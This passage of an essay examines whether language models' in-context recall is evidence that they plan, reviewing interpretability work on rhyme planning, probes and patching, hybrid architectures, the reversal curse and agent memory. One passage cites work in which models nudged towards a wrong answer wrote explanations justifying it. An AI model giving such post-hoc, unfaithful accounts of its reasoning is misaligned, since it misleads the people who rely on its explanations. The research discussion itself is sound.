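For the second condition, Maar and colleagues took finished couplets, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word. One such fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", from a couplet whose first line ended in "brick". If the model had prepared the line for that rhyme, it should choose "trick" or another rhyme for "brick" more often than chance. All 23 models favoured the original rhyme in this way, and when a line had been written with an added vector, they favoured the new rhyme about as strongly. Maar and colleagues conclude that all language models with at least about a billion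 weights do this sort of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen were more cautious after studying five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, in which they found forward planning but little backward planning. When they amplified the features for a new rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to it about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for their ordinary rhymes. The middle of the second line also changed, but it did not suit the new rhyme any better. When the researchers removed the last word and kept amplifying the new rhyme, the models were as likely to supply it after the original wording as after the changed wording.

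One difference between the two tests probably matters. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could favour a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen intervened on the first line, so they had to keep it, and the model could get the rhyme from it whatever the second line contained. A modest contribution from the middle words would show up in the first test but could easily go undetected in the second.

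Topic could also explain Maar and colleagues' result. Lines that rhyme with "light" may tend to be about darkness and brightness, so the added vector could encode that topic as well as the rhyme. A line about something golden might then end in "light" because of its topic. The researchers rebuilt the most unbalanced sets of lines around 17 different rhyming words, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

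Backward planning, where it appears, seems to cover only a few words. When Maar and colleagues changed the rhyme for "brick", "every trick" became "sun and rain", and the words before that stayed the same. Hanna and Ameisen found features in their larger models that produced whole phrases such as "in the night". But when they amplified such features in ordinary stories, at most 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and had adapted to it. Haiku's two lines both begin "His hunger was", so although its plan existed before the line began, in this example it changed only the last few words.

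### How planning changes with size

The effect of model size is clearer for very short plans, because it is easy to say which words should lead to the planned one. In Hanna and Ameisen's test with "a" and "an", the two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Setting features for words such as "accountant" to zero made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which seem to have much of the mechanism but often fail to use it.

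A model could choose "an" without looking ahead if it treated "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen address this objection with a second task. After "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", the model should write "is", because one cat is left. The smaller models tended to write "are" and then correctly gave the number as 1. They could do the subtraction, but the answer did not affect their choice of verb. The models with at least 8 billion weights always got the verb right, and it is hard to see "is 1" as a single unit.

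Maar and colleagues also tested articles. When they pushed a model from "eye" towards "heart" at the end of a question, it used "an" less and "a" more, and all 23 models showed this kind of shift. This result can be reconciled with the finding that small models always chose "a", because the two studies differ in how weak an effect can be and still count as planning. If a push raised a model's use of "an" from 5% to 15%, Maar and colleagues would count it as planning, but the same model would fail a test that looked only at its preferred article. In both studies, planning gets stronger with model size.

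### What a probe can find and what the model uses

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read some piece of information from a model's activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the rhyming word of the second line from the activations at the line break. For an activation h, such a probe computes

p = softmax(W × h + b),

where training sets W and b, the softmax function turns the results into probabilities, and p gives a probability for each possible word. The probes worked well in the largest models of three families. In Gemma 3, their advantage over probes placed one token later grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion. In ordinary text, similar probes could not predict a word eight tokens ahead any better than word frequencies could, so the couplets do seem to bring out something special.

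Ma and Rui then used activation patching to check whether the models used this information. For example, while the model continued from a line ending in "fright", they inserted activations at one position from the same line ending in "fear" instead. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the line that supplied the activations, in 20 attempts for each of five such pairs.

| Model | Activations replaced at the rhyme word | Activations replaced at the line break |
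|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of 14 models in which activations at the line break had much effect on the rhyme. In that model, five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. In the other 13, replacing the activations at the line break produced the inserted rhyme no more than 7% of the time, even though probes could decode the rhyme there in some of them. Size can't fully explain the difference, because the Llama model, one of the 13, is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

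A model can easily contain information it does not use. Attention heads at the line break may collect the rhyme from the previous word without any later computation using it. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that a probe may be picking up facts about the present situation from which the future follows, or may have learned to compute the answer itself. In either case, a successful probe doesn't show that the model computed a plan.

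Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in stories. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal before the sentence began. In some models, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect. But when they replaced all the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, that animal appeared less than 10% of the time. There was little sign of backward planning either. One continuation introduced a "small, curious fox", using adjectives that would suit many other animals. The replacement covered only one position, however, so it would miss a plan spread over several.

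Even a successful intervention can be ambiguous. Replacing the activations at the word "fright" changes the rhyme in most models, but it may do so by changing the information the model has stored about the first line. A model that improvised, retrieving the rhyme only at the last moment, would respond the same way. Since Maar and colleagues mostly intervened at this word, their evidence for planning depends on the changes in the middle of the line. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their result for Gemma-3-27B is evidence for forward planning but does not test the second condition.

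In one small experiment, Maar and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that their intervention changed only the model's verb, and that the verb then changed its answer. They asked Gemma 3 27B how many of 7 keys were left after someone lost 4. Intervening at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. When they instead typed "is" into the prompt themselves, the model never answered "1", so the verb alone can't explain the answer. The intervention worked unusually well on this question. Across the test questions, it changed the number at most 9% of the time.

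### From rhymes to other tasks

A model may plan in one task and improvise in another. Gemma-2-2B, which improvised the carrot couplet, planned parts of some computer programs. In one task from *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Features for a "1" that would come later in the line caused it to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. They examined 60 tasks that the model could solve and classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. The other 36 got no clear label, so these figures are not a good estimate of how often the model plans.

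Planning also relies on different parts of a model in different tasks. Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B accounted for 59–93% of the effect of changing the rhyme in the four couplets that Maar and colleagues analysed. These heads contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question, and a different head contributed most.

Hanna and Ameisen tried a Spanish version of their article task, in which "pulpo" (octopus) requires "el" rather than "la". They found few planning features, and none of their models chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, even though the task has almost the same form as the English one. The models' Spanish may simply be weak. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the common patterns that matter most for predicting text.

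Successful plans often have the same general form, in which one feature represents the goal and others adjust the words leading to it. Plans in different tasks can share this form but use separate mechanisms, in which case repairing one mechanism wouldn't improve planning in the other task. Planning in one task is some evidence that a model is large and well trained enough to plan in another, but these experiments give little reason to expect more than that.

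### From a latent plan to a good written one

Latent planning is weak evidence that a model can write the readable project plan the manager wants, because the test for latent planning does not require the plan to be good. When the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which Google had not yet trained to follow instructions, tried to write the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. It got the formula right when researchers suppressed the minus-sign features. The base version solved all 11 tasks that the instruction-trained model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 that it had planned. The planned tasks may have been harder, but the base version was sometimes planning towards a wrong answer.

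A latent plan can even make written reasoning worse. Maar and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote explanations to justify it. Maar and colleagues see this as planning, since the model must have had the answer before it wrote the explanation.

The latent plans in these studies are also far smaller than a plan for a six-month project. A model might write a decent project plan without much latent planning, by writing one step, reading it and working out the next. None of these studies also scored its models on long written plans, so how closely latent planning and written planning are correlated is an open question.

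### From recall to planning

One point in favour of inferring planning from recall is that a transformer that plans has to retrieve its plan. Suppose a model represents "rabbit" at the line break and then writes "His". When it processes "His", it starts from that token alone, which contains nothing about rabbits. The plan is still in the cache of intermediate results for the line break, but it can affect the next word only if an attention head reads it from there. Attention also has to retrieve the plan for every later word, though it may read it from a word in between that has already retrieved it.

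Researchers have observed this retrieval. The two rhyming heads in Gemma 2 9B attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they have a substantial effect only at certain points, usually near its end. In the larger Qwen3 models, features that mark the approaching end of a line cause attention heads to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen took couplets that the models had completed correctly and redirected the attention of five such heads away from the end of the first line, the models rhymed far less often.

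This kind of retrieval resembles in-context recall, except that the model has to find its own earlier representation of a word it has not yet written. The same attention heads might do both, but nobody seems to have checked.

Maar and colleagues came closest to disabling recall and measuring planning. They prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. With both blocked, the model could no longer rhyme well. With only one blocked, it still planned well, though the middle of the second line led up to the rhyme best when nothing was blocked. But blocking both positions also hides the sound that the model has to rhyme with, so its failure to rhyme does not show that its planning was impaired.

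No published experiment seems to have disabled a model's recall more generally and then measured its latent planning. One could start with the 50 attention heads that Gema and colleagues removed from Qwen3-8B to destroy its score on a needle-in-a-haystack test. Removing the same heads while the model writes couplets would show whether the final rhyme and the words before it still fit together. In a control task, the model would only have to name a rhyme for the last word of the first line. If it could still do that but no longer chose the earlier words of the second line to lead up to the rhyme, planning would depend on some of the same heads as recall.

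As with other ablations, a negative result would need careful interpretation, because information can take more than one route. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports an example from a model that takes both images and text and had to answer with a letter from a picture. When the researchers blocked 32 important attention heads from accessing the picture, the answer survived in 88.2% of cases. It survived in 96.4% when they blocked only an earlier group of tokens from the picture, and in 2.6% when they blocked both.

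Even if planning depends on recall, good recall is weak evidence of planning. Transformers much smaller than the smallest Qwen3 model have induction heads for copying, yet that model always wrote "a" where "an" was right. Recall can also make planning unnecessary. Llama-3.1-70B could get the rhyme from the last word of the first line when needed, so choosing an ending in advance was less useful. Better recall of the first line would improve such a model's couplets without making it plan.

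Written plans depend on recall more obviously, since a model has to look back at what it has already written. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), two models worked through lists of records in writing. Disabling enough of the attention heads they used to find the next item hurt performance more than disabling random heads in the same layers. The tasks were finding and counting records, not planning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that a Qwen model trained to reason concentrated more of its attention on a few key sentences in a written argument than the version without that training did, but a Llama model showed no such difference.

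If the manager's model sets a budget in step 2 of its plan, it has to find that figure again when it chooses a supplier in step 9. If it can't, its plan will probably contradict itself. The model also has to decide which steps the project needs, which a needle test doesn't require.

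## Architectural differences that block the inference

A colleague might tell the manager that nothing about human recall and planning applies to her model, because it is a transformer with no hippocampus and no childhood. That is too quick. An AI system differs from people in countless ways, and many of them have no bearing on her argument. A difference blocks the step from capacity A to capacity B only if the answer to at least one of these questions is yes:

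1. Does it remove the mechanism that links A and B in the reference group?
2. Does it supply A by a substitute, so that a system can have A without that mechanism?
3. Does it remove something else that B needs?

An architectural difference that removes or bypasses the link undermines the fourth premise, that the link holds in this system. One that removes something else B needs undermines the fifth, that the system has whatever else B needs. Any other difference leaves the argument as strong as it was. For example, running on silicon doesn't weaken the argument unless someone can say what the silicon takes away.

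Substitutes for the shared mechanism are easy to overlook because the system does have A. Suppose that half of all systems have the mechanism, that B is 90% likely with it and 30% likely without it, and that no system can do A any other way. Finding A then raises the chance of B from 60% to 90%. If every system is given a search tool that does A, they all pass the test for A, so passing no longer raises the chance of B above 60%, even though the tool has not made any system worse at B.

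### Agents that store events

In people, the best-supported link is between remembering events and imagining scenes, perhaps because both involve recombining stored details. Some AI agents store events without recombining them, including SOAR, an early design that Boyle and Blomkvist discuss in *Elements of Episodic Memory*. SOAR copies its current situation into a store and later retrieves it from a partial cue, but it doesn't select, alter or combine what it stores. Its correct retrieval of a past event is no reason to think it could construct a new one, because it lacks the mechanism that the two abilities may share in people.

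SOAR still benefited considerably from its memory store. In a tank game, it learned to dodge missiles, which a version without the store did not reliably do, and it could plan routes through places it was not currently sensing. The missing mechanism rules out one way of using memory to plan, but not others.

The humanoid robot iCub does recombine past episodes. Mohan and colleagues asked it to build the tallest tower it could from blocks. It had previously encountered each block with only one other shape, so the best solution required it to combine several past episodes into a new arrangement. iCub's memory is as artificial as SOAR's, but because it recombines episodes, the inference from recall to imagination is not blocked.

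DQN, which DeepMind built to play Atari games, has a store that serves a different purpose. At each step it records the state of the game, its action, the change in score and the next state. Training then draws random batches of these records to improve the network that predicts how rewarding each action will be. Boyle reports in *Experience Replay Algorithms and the Function of Episodic Memory* that disabling this replay sometimes made performance worse by a factor of about ten. But DQN never consults the store when it chooses a move, so a perfect record of an earlier game there is no evidence that the agent can use that game to decide what to do next.

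Another algorithm, Model-Free Episodic Control, does consult its stored experiences. It looks for similar past situations and repeats whichever action brought the most reward. In a three-dimensional maze with very few rewards, it learned quickly, while none of the algorithms it was compared with learned a rewarding strategy. Its decisions depend on recall but involve little planning, because it repeats what worked before.

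Hung and colleagues developed an agent called Temporal Value Transport (TVT). In one task, it has to fetch a key, collect small rewards for a while, open a door with the key, note the colour of a square behind it, collect more small rewards, and then press the button that matches the square. Endel Tulving proposed a similar test for children and animals, who must pick up a tool now because they will need it somewhere else later. TVT solves its task reliably and needs its memory to do so, but it does not compute possible futures, so Boyle and Blomkvist think it is unlikely to be imagining anything.

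A second agent with a similar memory did worse at such tasks. It lacked TVT's mechanism for revising the value of an early action, such as taking the key, once a later reward arrives. The fifth premise clearly fails here, because both agents could store and retrieve events but the task also required this mechanism, which only TVT had. Boyle and Blomkvist also warn against concluding that agents with event memory cannot imagine the future, because there is little evidence either way.

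DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, calls most memory in current AI models a poor approximation of human episodic memory, but expects richer versions to improve planning, partly because memory and planning are linked in people. That forecast is reasonable for an agent that can recombine what it retrieves. Examining the memory store alone cannot show whether an agent built on a language model can do this, because the store may return old notes unchanged and the model may then combine them in its prompt into something new. The three questions therefore apply to the whole agent.

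### A running summary in place of the text

A transformer's attention heads can look up any earlier position in a cache that grows with the input. State-space models, such as Mamba, instead keep a fixed-size block of numbers and update it after every token. *Priming* (2026) describes this recurrent state as a "fading memory" that necessarily loses information as the input gets longer.

Exact copying suffers because the state can hold only so many bits. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, each token can carry 15 bits of information, so an arbitrary passage of 1,000 tokens can carry up to 15,000 bits. If the state holds only 12,000, at least two different passages must produce the same state, and the model cannot copy both correctly. Ordinary text is more predictable, so it takes fewer bits. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves a related limit for one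 recall task, in which a pure state-space model's memory must grow at least in proportion to W log W, where W measures the size of the task.

The practical differences can be large. *Echo* (2026) cites a study in which an attention model with 70 million weights recalled values for given keys better than a model with 1.4 billion weights and no attention. Tests on natural text can hide such differences. A model that has just seen "to be or not to" can supply "be" without remembering the passage it is supposed to copy. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) therefore compares accuracy with and without the source passage and counts only the gain as memory.

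A failure of recall also means something different in a pure state-space model, because the model would have to carry a latent plan in its fixed-size running state, where no lookup is necessary, while a transformer keeps the plan in its cache and retrieves it with attention. Storing a planned rhyme word such as "rabbit" takes far less room than storing a thousand tokens, so a state-space model might be able to plan a rhyme but not copy a page. This is a prediction from the design, and testing it would require the same interventions on rhymes that researchers have used on transformers.

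Many recent models are hybrids that combine attention with a recurrent state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They had each model read a context, deleted either the attention cache or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. With only the cache, the models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy at looking up a value or a list item. With only the recurrent state, accuracy fell to zero. The pattern reversed for instructions about which language to answer in. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy with only the state, but followed the instruction only about 1% of the time with only the cache.

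In one example, the context was "Answer only in French". With only the cache, the model could say that the requested language was French, but it replied to "Hello, how are you?" in English. An intact hybrid has both channels and should not be expected to fail this way. But the experiment shows that recalling a requirement and acting on it can rely on different parts of a model, and the manager needs a model that can both find her deadline and produce a plan that meets it.

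Deleting half of a model's memory might impair the model generally. To test this, Afendulev and colleagues combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language specified in the second, so general impairment is an unlikely explanation for the effects of deletion.

The recurrent state holds some information about what the model read. Using only this state, the models tended to answer wrongly that "sleep" had been in a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and that "sunlight" had been in one containing "sunflower" and "moonlight". Psychologists have found similar false memories in people. Models without any attention manage some exact recall, so the zero score does not mean that recurrent states can never support it. These hybrids seem to have learned during training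 to use attention for exact recall instead.

Some transformer-SSM hybrids need only a few attention heads for retrieval. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a model that keeps the 20 attention heads that matter most for retrieval and cuts the size parameter of the recurrent states from 64 to 8. The model still did well on retrieval-heavy benchmarks. A needle-in-a-haystack score for such a model mostly measures a small group of heads, so the correlation between recall and planning in earlier transformers may not apply to it.

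A third result concerns tasks that require more than recall. Suppose a text lists five names, makes a long series of swaps between numbered pointers to those names, and then asks which name pointer 1 picks out. The model must track the pointer and then look up the name. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that a hybrid can solve this task by using recurrent layers for the tracking and attention for the lookup. A purely recurrent model cannot, and neither can a pure transformer in a single pass if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right. A transformer could therefore have perfect recall and still lack the tracking ability this task needs. However, the proof that a hybrid can solve the task shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

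### Facts that run one way

Someone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can usually say who directed it. Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on such statements about invented people often could not answer the reversed question. This failure, known as the reversal curse, affects facts learned during training much more than facts in the prompt, which models can use quite flexibly.

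*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when researchers fix its failure to answer questions that reverse a learned fact. The training data stated many facts in both directions, so that models could learn that the relations were reversible, but stated the test facts in only one. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to 0% on the reversed questions. Two other training methods did better. One hides random words and has the model restore them using the text on both sides. The other keeps left-to-right prediction but puts a partly hidden copy of each statement before the full one.

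| Type of fact | Restoring hidden words | Predicting left to right after a partly hidden copy | Either method, if the answer to the reversed question is never a training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Descriptions of fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two methods used different models for the nonsense words and celebrities, so the gap between their scores may not come from the training alone. The scores of zero are more informative, because reversal worked only if training had sometimes required the model to produce the name that answers the reversed question.

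Even then, the models did not seem to store one fact usable in both directions. Their activations for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. In one kind of model, the probe could not distinguish that step from a step to an unrelated fact, and in the other, the probe confused it with a step to a different fact about the same person. The simplest explanation is that the models learned each direction as a separate fact, although this kind of probe would miss a more complicated connection.

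In people, knowing a fact in one direction is evidence of knowing it in the other. Models given ordinary left-to-right training lack the link that supports this inference. The repaired models answer reversed questions correctly, but apparently through a substitute for that link, so their success is only weak evidence that they could use the same fact in other ways that training did not cover.

Diffusion language models fill in hidden positions in a text instead of writing strictly from left to right, and researchers have reported that they suffer less from the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the improvement to hiding words at random, using attention in both directions, and passing on information about a token through attention in a form that does not depend on its position. Being a diffusion model is not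 itself the cause. *DiffER* (2026) finds that such models still have the problem, partly because their training data contains more facts in one direction than in the other. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to overcome it in a left-to-right model just by changing the training data.

To predict whether a model will fail, one therefore has to know what it was trained to predict, not only that it writes from left to right. The manager may not have this problem if her list of suppliers is in the prompt, because the model can probably use the list in either direction. She should be more careful about a supplier that appears only in the model's training data.

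### Search tools and long inputs

When an agent searches its saved notes or rereads a complete log of its work, in-context recall replaces long-term memory. A person with severe amnesia could use a diary in much the same way, but this would not show that she could imagine future events.

The substitution blocks some inferences but not others. A diary is enough for the model to check a schedule against decisions that the manager's team made in March. It does not show that the model learned from those decisions and will do the next project better, because finding a note does not change the weights. The model also has to start the search itself, so a note about a supplier's missed deadline will not help if the model never searches for deadlines.

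DeChant gives three reasons why long inputs are unlikely to replace a separate episodic memory. Reprocessing an agent's whole history at every step would be very inefficient, an agent might run for decades, and performance tends to deteriorate when inputs get very long. The argument about length still seems sound. An agent that read and wrote a million tokens a day would fill a million-token window on the first day and need about 180 such windows for a six-month project. The argument about deterioration seems weaker now, because Opus 4.6 far outscored an earlier Anthropic model on a million-token needle test, although finding eight needles is much easier than making sense of half a year's work.

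### Writing as extra computation

A transformer with 40 layers passes information through each layer once and then has to output a token. If a problem requires more than 40 steps, each depending on the one before, the model may run out of layers. When it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the next pass can start from it at the first layer. Similarly, a student may be able to solve a problem with pen and paper but not in her head.

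Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that transformers cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass, and that each extra written step in principle extends what they can do. Experiments fit this. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a reasoning model did better on hard mathematics and science questions when allowed more tokens for thinking. Dutta and colleagues found several circuits inside a model that used information from the written steps to put together the answer.

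Under the third question, demanding an immediate answer can block the inference from recall to planning because it removes the serial steps that a long plan needs. Turning on written reasoning restores those steps, so the inference can be blocked in one setting and not the other, even with the same weights. A statement such as "transformers cannot plan" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how much the model may write. Extra steps do not guarantee success, because a model that misjudges which task must come first can repeat that error throughout its written reasoning.

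The written steps can also substitute for latent planning, which matters to someone studying latent planning and hardly at all to the manager.

### Predicting where people and models fail alike

A known difference in architecture can also predict which human patterns will carry over to a model. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, tried this with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. On a standard account, people name a picture by choosing a word that fits its meaning and then assembling the sounds. A patient who calls a cat a "dog" has probably chosen the wrong word, while one who says "mat" has probably assembled the sounds incorrectly.

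LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images and text, names pictures by outputting tokens and has no stage at which it assembles sounds. Yang and colleagues predicted that a damaged LLaVA would make word-choice errors on the same pictures as patients, but sound-based errors on different ones. They damaged the model by multiplying many of its weights by random amounts, collected about 37 million attempts to name 175 pictures, and compared these with the answers of 88 patients. The table shows how closely the model's and the patients' rankings of the pictures agreed for each type of response.

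| Type of response | Prediction | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | Same pictures | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Unrelated word | Same pictures | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Word related in both meaning and sound | Same pictures | 0.41 | 0.27 to 0.52 |
| Word related in meaning | Same pictures | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| No response | None | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| Nonword that sounds like the target | None | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
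| Real word that sounds like the target | Different pictures | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| Invented word unlike the target | Different pictures | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

All six firm predictions came true, but even matching errors do not establish a shared mechanism. The nonwords are the most interesting case, because people are thought to produce them when they assemble a word's sounds incorrectly, and LLaVA does not assemble sounds. Yang and colleagues conclude that patients and the model produce nonwords on the same pictures because those pictures are generally difficult for both, though the mechanisms differ.

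The contrast is less sharp than the two groups of predictions suggest, because the intervals for words related in meaning and words related in sound overlap. When the researchers damaged one layer at a time, the correlation for similar-sounding words reached 0.27 at layer 19. That is hard to reconcile with their description of it as flat across all layers, although chance will always somewhat inflate the highest of 40 results. The claim that LLaVA "lacks sounds" also needs a narrow reading. Language models that write rhyming couplets clearly have some information about how words sound, so LLaVA can only be missing the stage where similar-sounding words compete to be spoken.

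Yang and colleagues also ran four smaller models, whose correct answers also correlated with the patients', at between 0.21 and 0.27. Those runs cannot show whether the split between meaning and sound appears in smaller models. The method still suits the manager's problem. If a model lacks a part that only some kinds of planning need, the human evidence should fail to carry over to the model for those kinds only, and a researcher can predict this before running the test.

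### When the mechanism is merely different

Any list of differences between people and machines can tempt readers to conclude that the machine lacks the capacity, an error Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. They judge a method by how generally it works, not by whether people use it.

They consider the reply that human cognition must be the right standard, because humans are the only undisputed examples of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They agree that research has to start from human capacities, but they think researchers should be ready to revise those categories and should not define them by what a system is made of. If recall meant retrieval by neurons, no experiment could ever show that a computer recalls anything.

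The three questions avoid this mistake because none of them is about whether a mechanism is human. The human mechanism matters only when someone has used evidence about people as a reason to expect B, and the question then is whether that reason still applies. If it doesn't, the system may still have B through a different mechanism. TVT probably does not imagine the future, so the argument from human memory and imagination does not apply to it, but its success in fetching the key is still direct evidence about its behaviour.

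Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that a particular objection to how a system works can be valid, but that if critics dismiss every success because of the underlying process, no result could change their minds. Gilestro asks critics to name a measurable result in advance and to apply the same standard to people and animals. Bumblebees have only about a million neurons, yet after watching another bee roll a distant ball to a target for sugar, they rolled a nearer ball instead of copying exactly what they had seen. Someone who says that a small brain rules out such flexibility has to explain what the small brain lacks. The claim that an architectural difference removes a shared mechanism meets Gilestro's demand, because ablation and patching could prove it wrong.

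One remaining disagreement is about how to define B. TVT does some planning if planning means taking early steps that bring later benefits. But if it means representing possible futures and choosing between them, a system without such representations lacks part of B itself. Answering questions about mechanisms can't settle which definition to use, so people who use different ones will keep disagreeing about the same agent.

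Researchers can also disagree about how closely two mechanisms must match, and the same difference can block one inference but not another. Boyle argues that DQN's records and human episodic memories belong to a common kind because both keep detailed, structured information about particular events. On that view, researchers can use experiments on DQN to study how memories of events support general learning, even though DQN samples its records at random and people do not. Boyle accepts that the comparison would fail for questions about the errors people make when reconstructing memories, since DQN doesn't reconstruct anything.

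The hardest cases are those where nobody knows what effect an architectural difference has. Gilestro thinks people who flatly deny that language models are intelligent now need to give a positive argument, but he grants that this is his most contested claim. Whoever bears the burden of proof, an unfamiliar kind of memory should make the manager less confident that her model can plan, but it is a poor reason to assume that the model can't.
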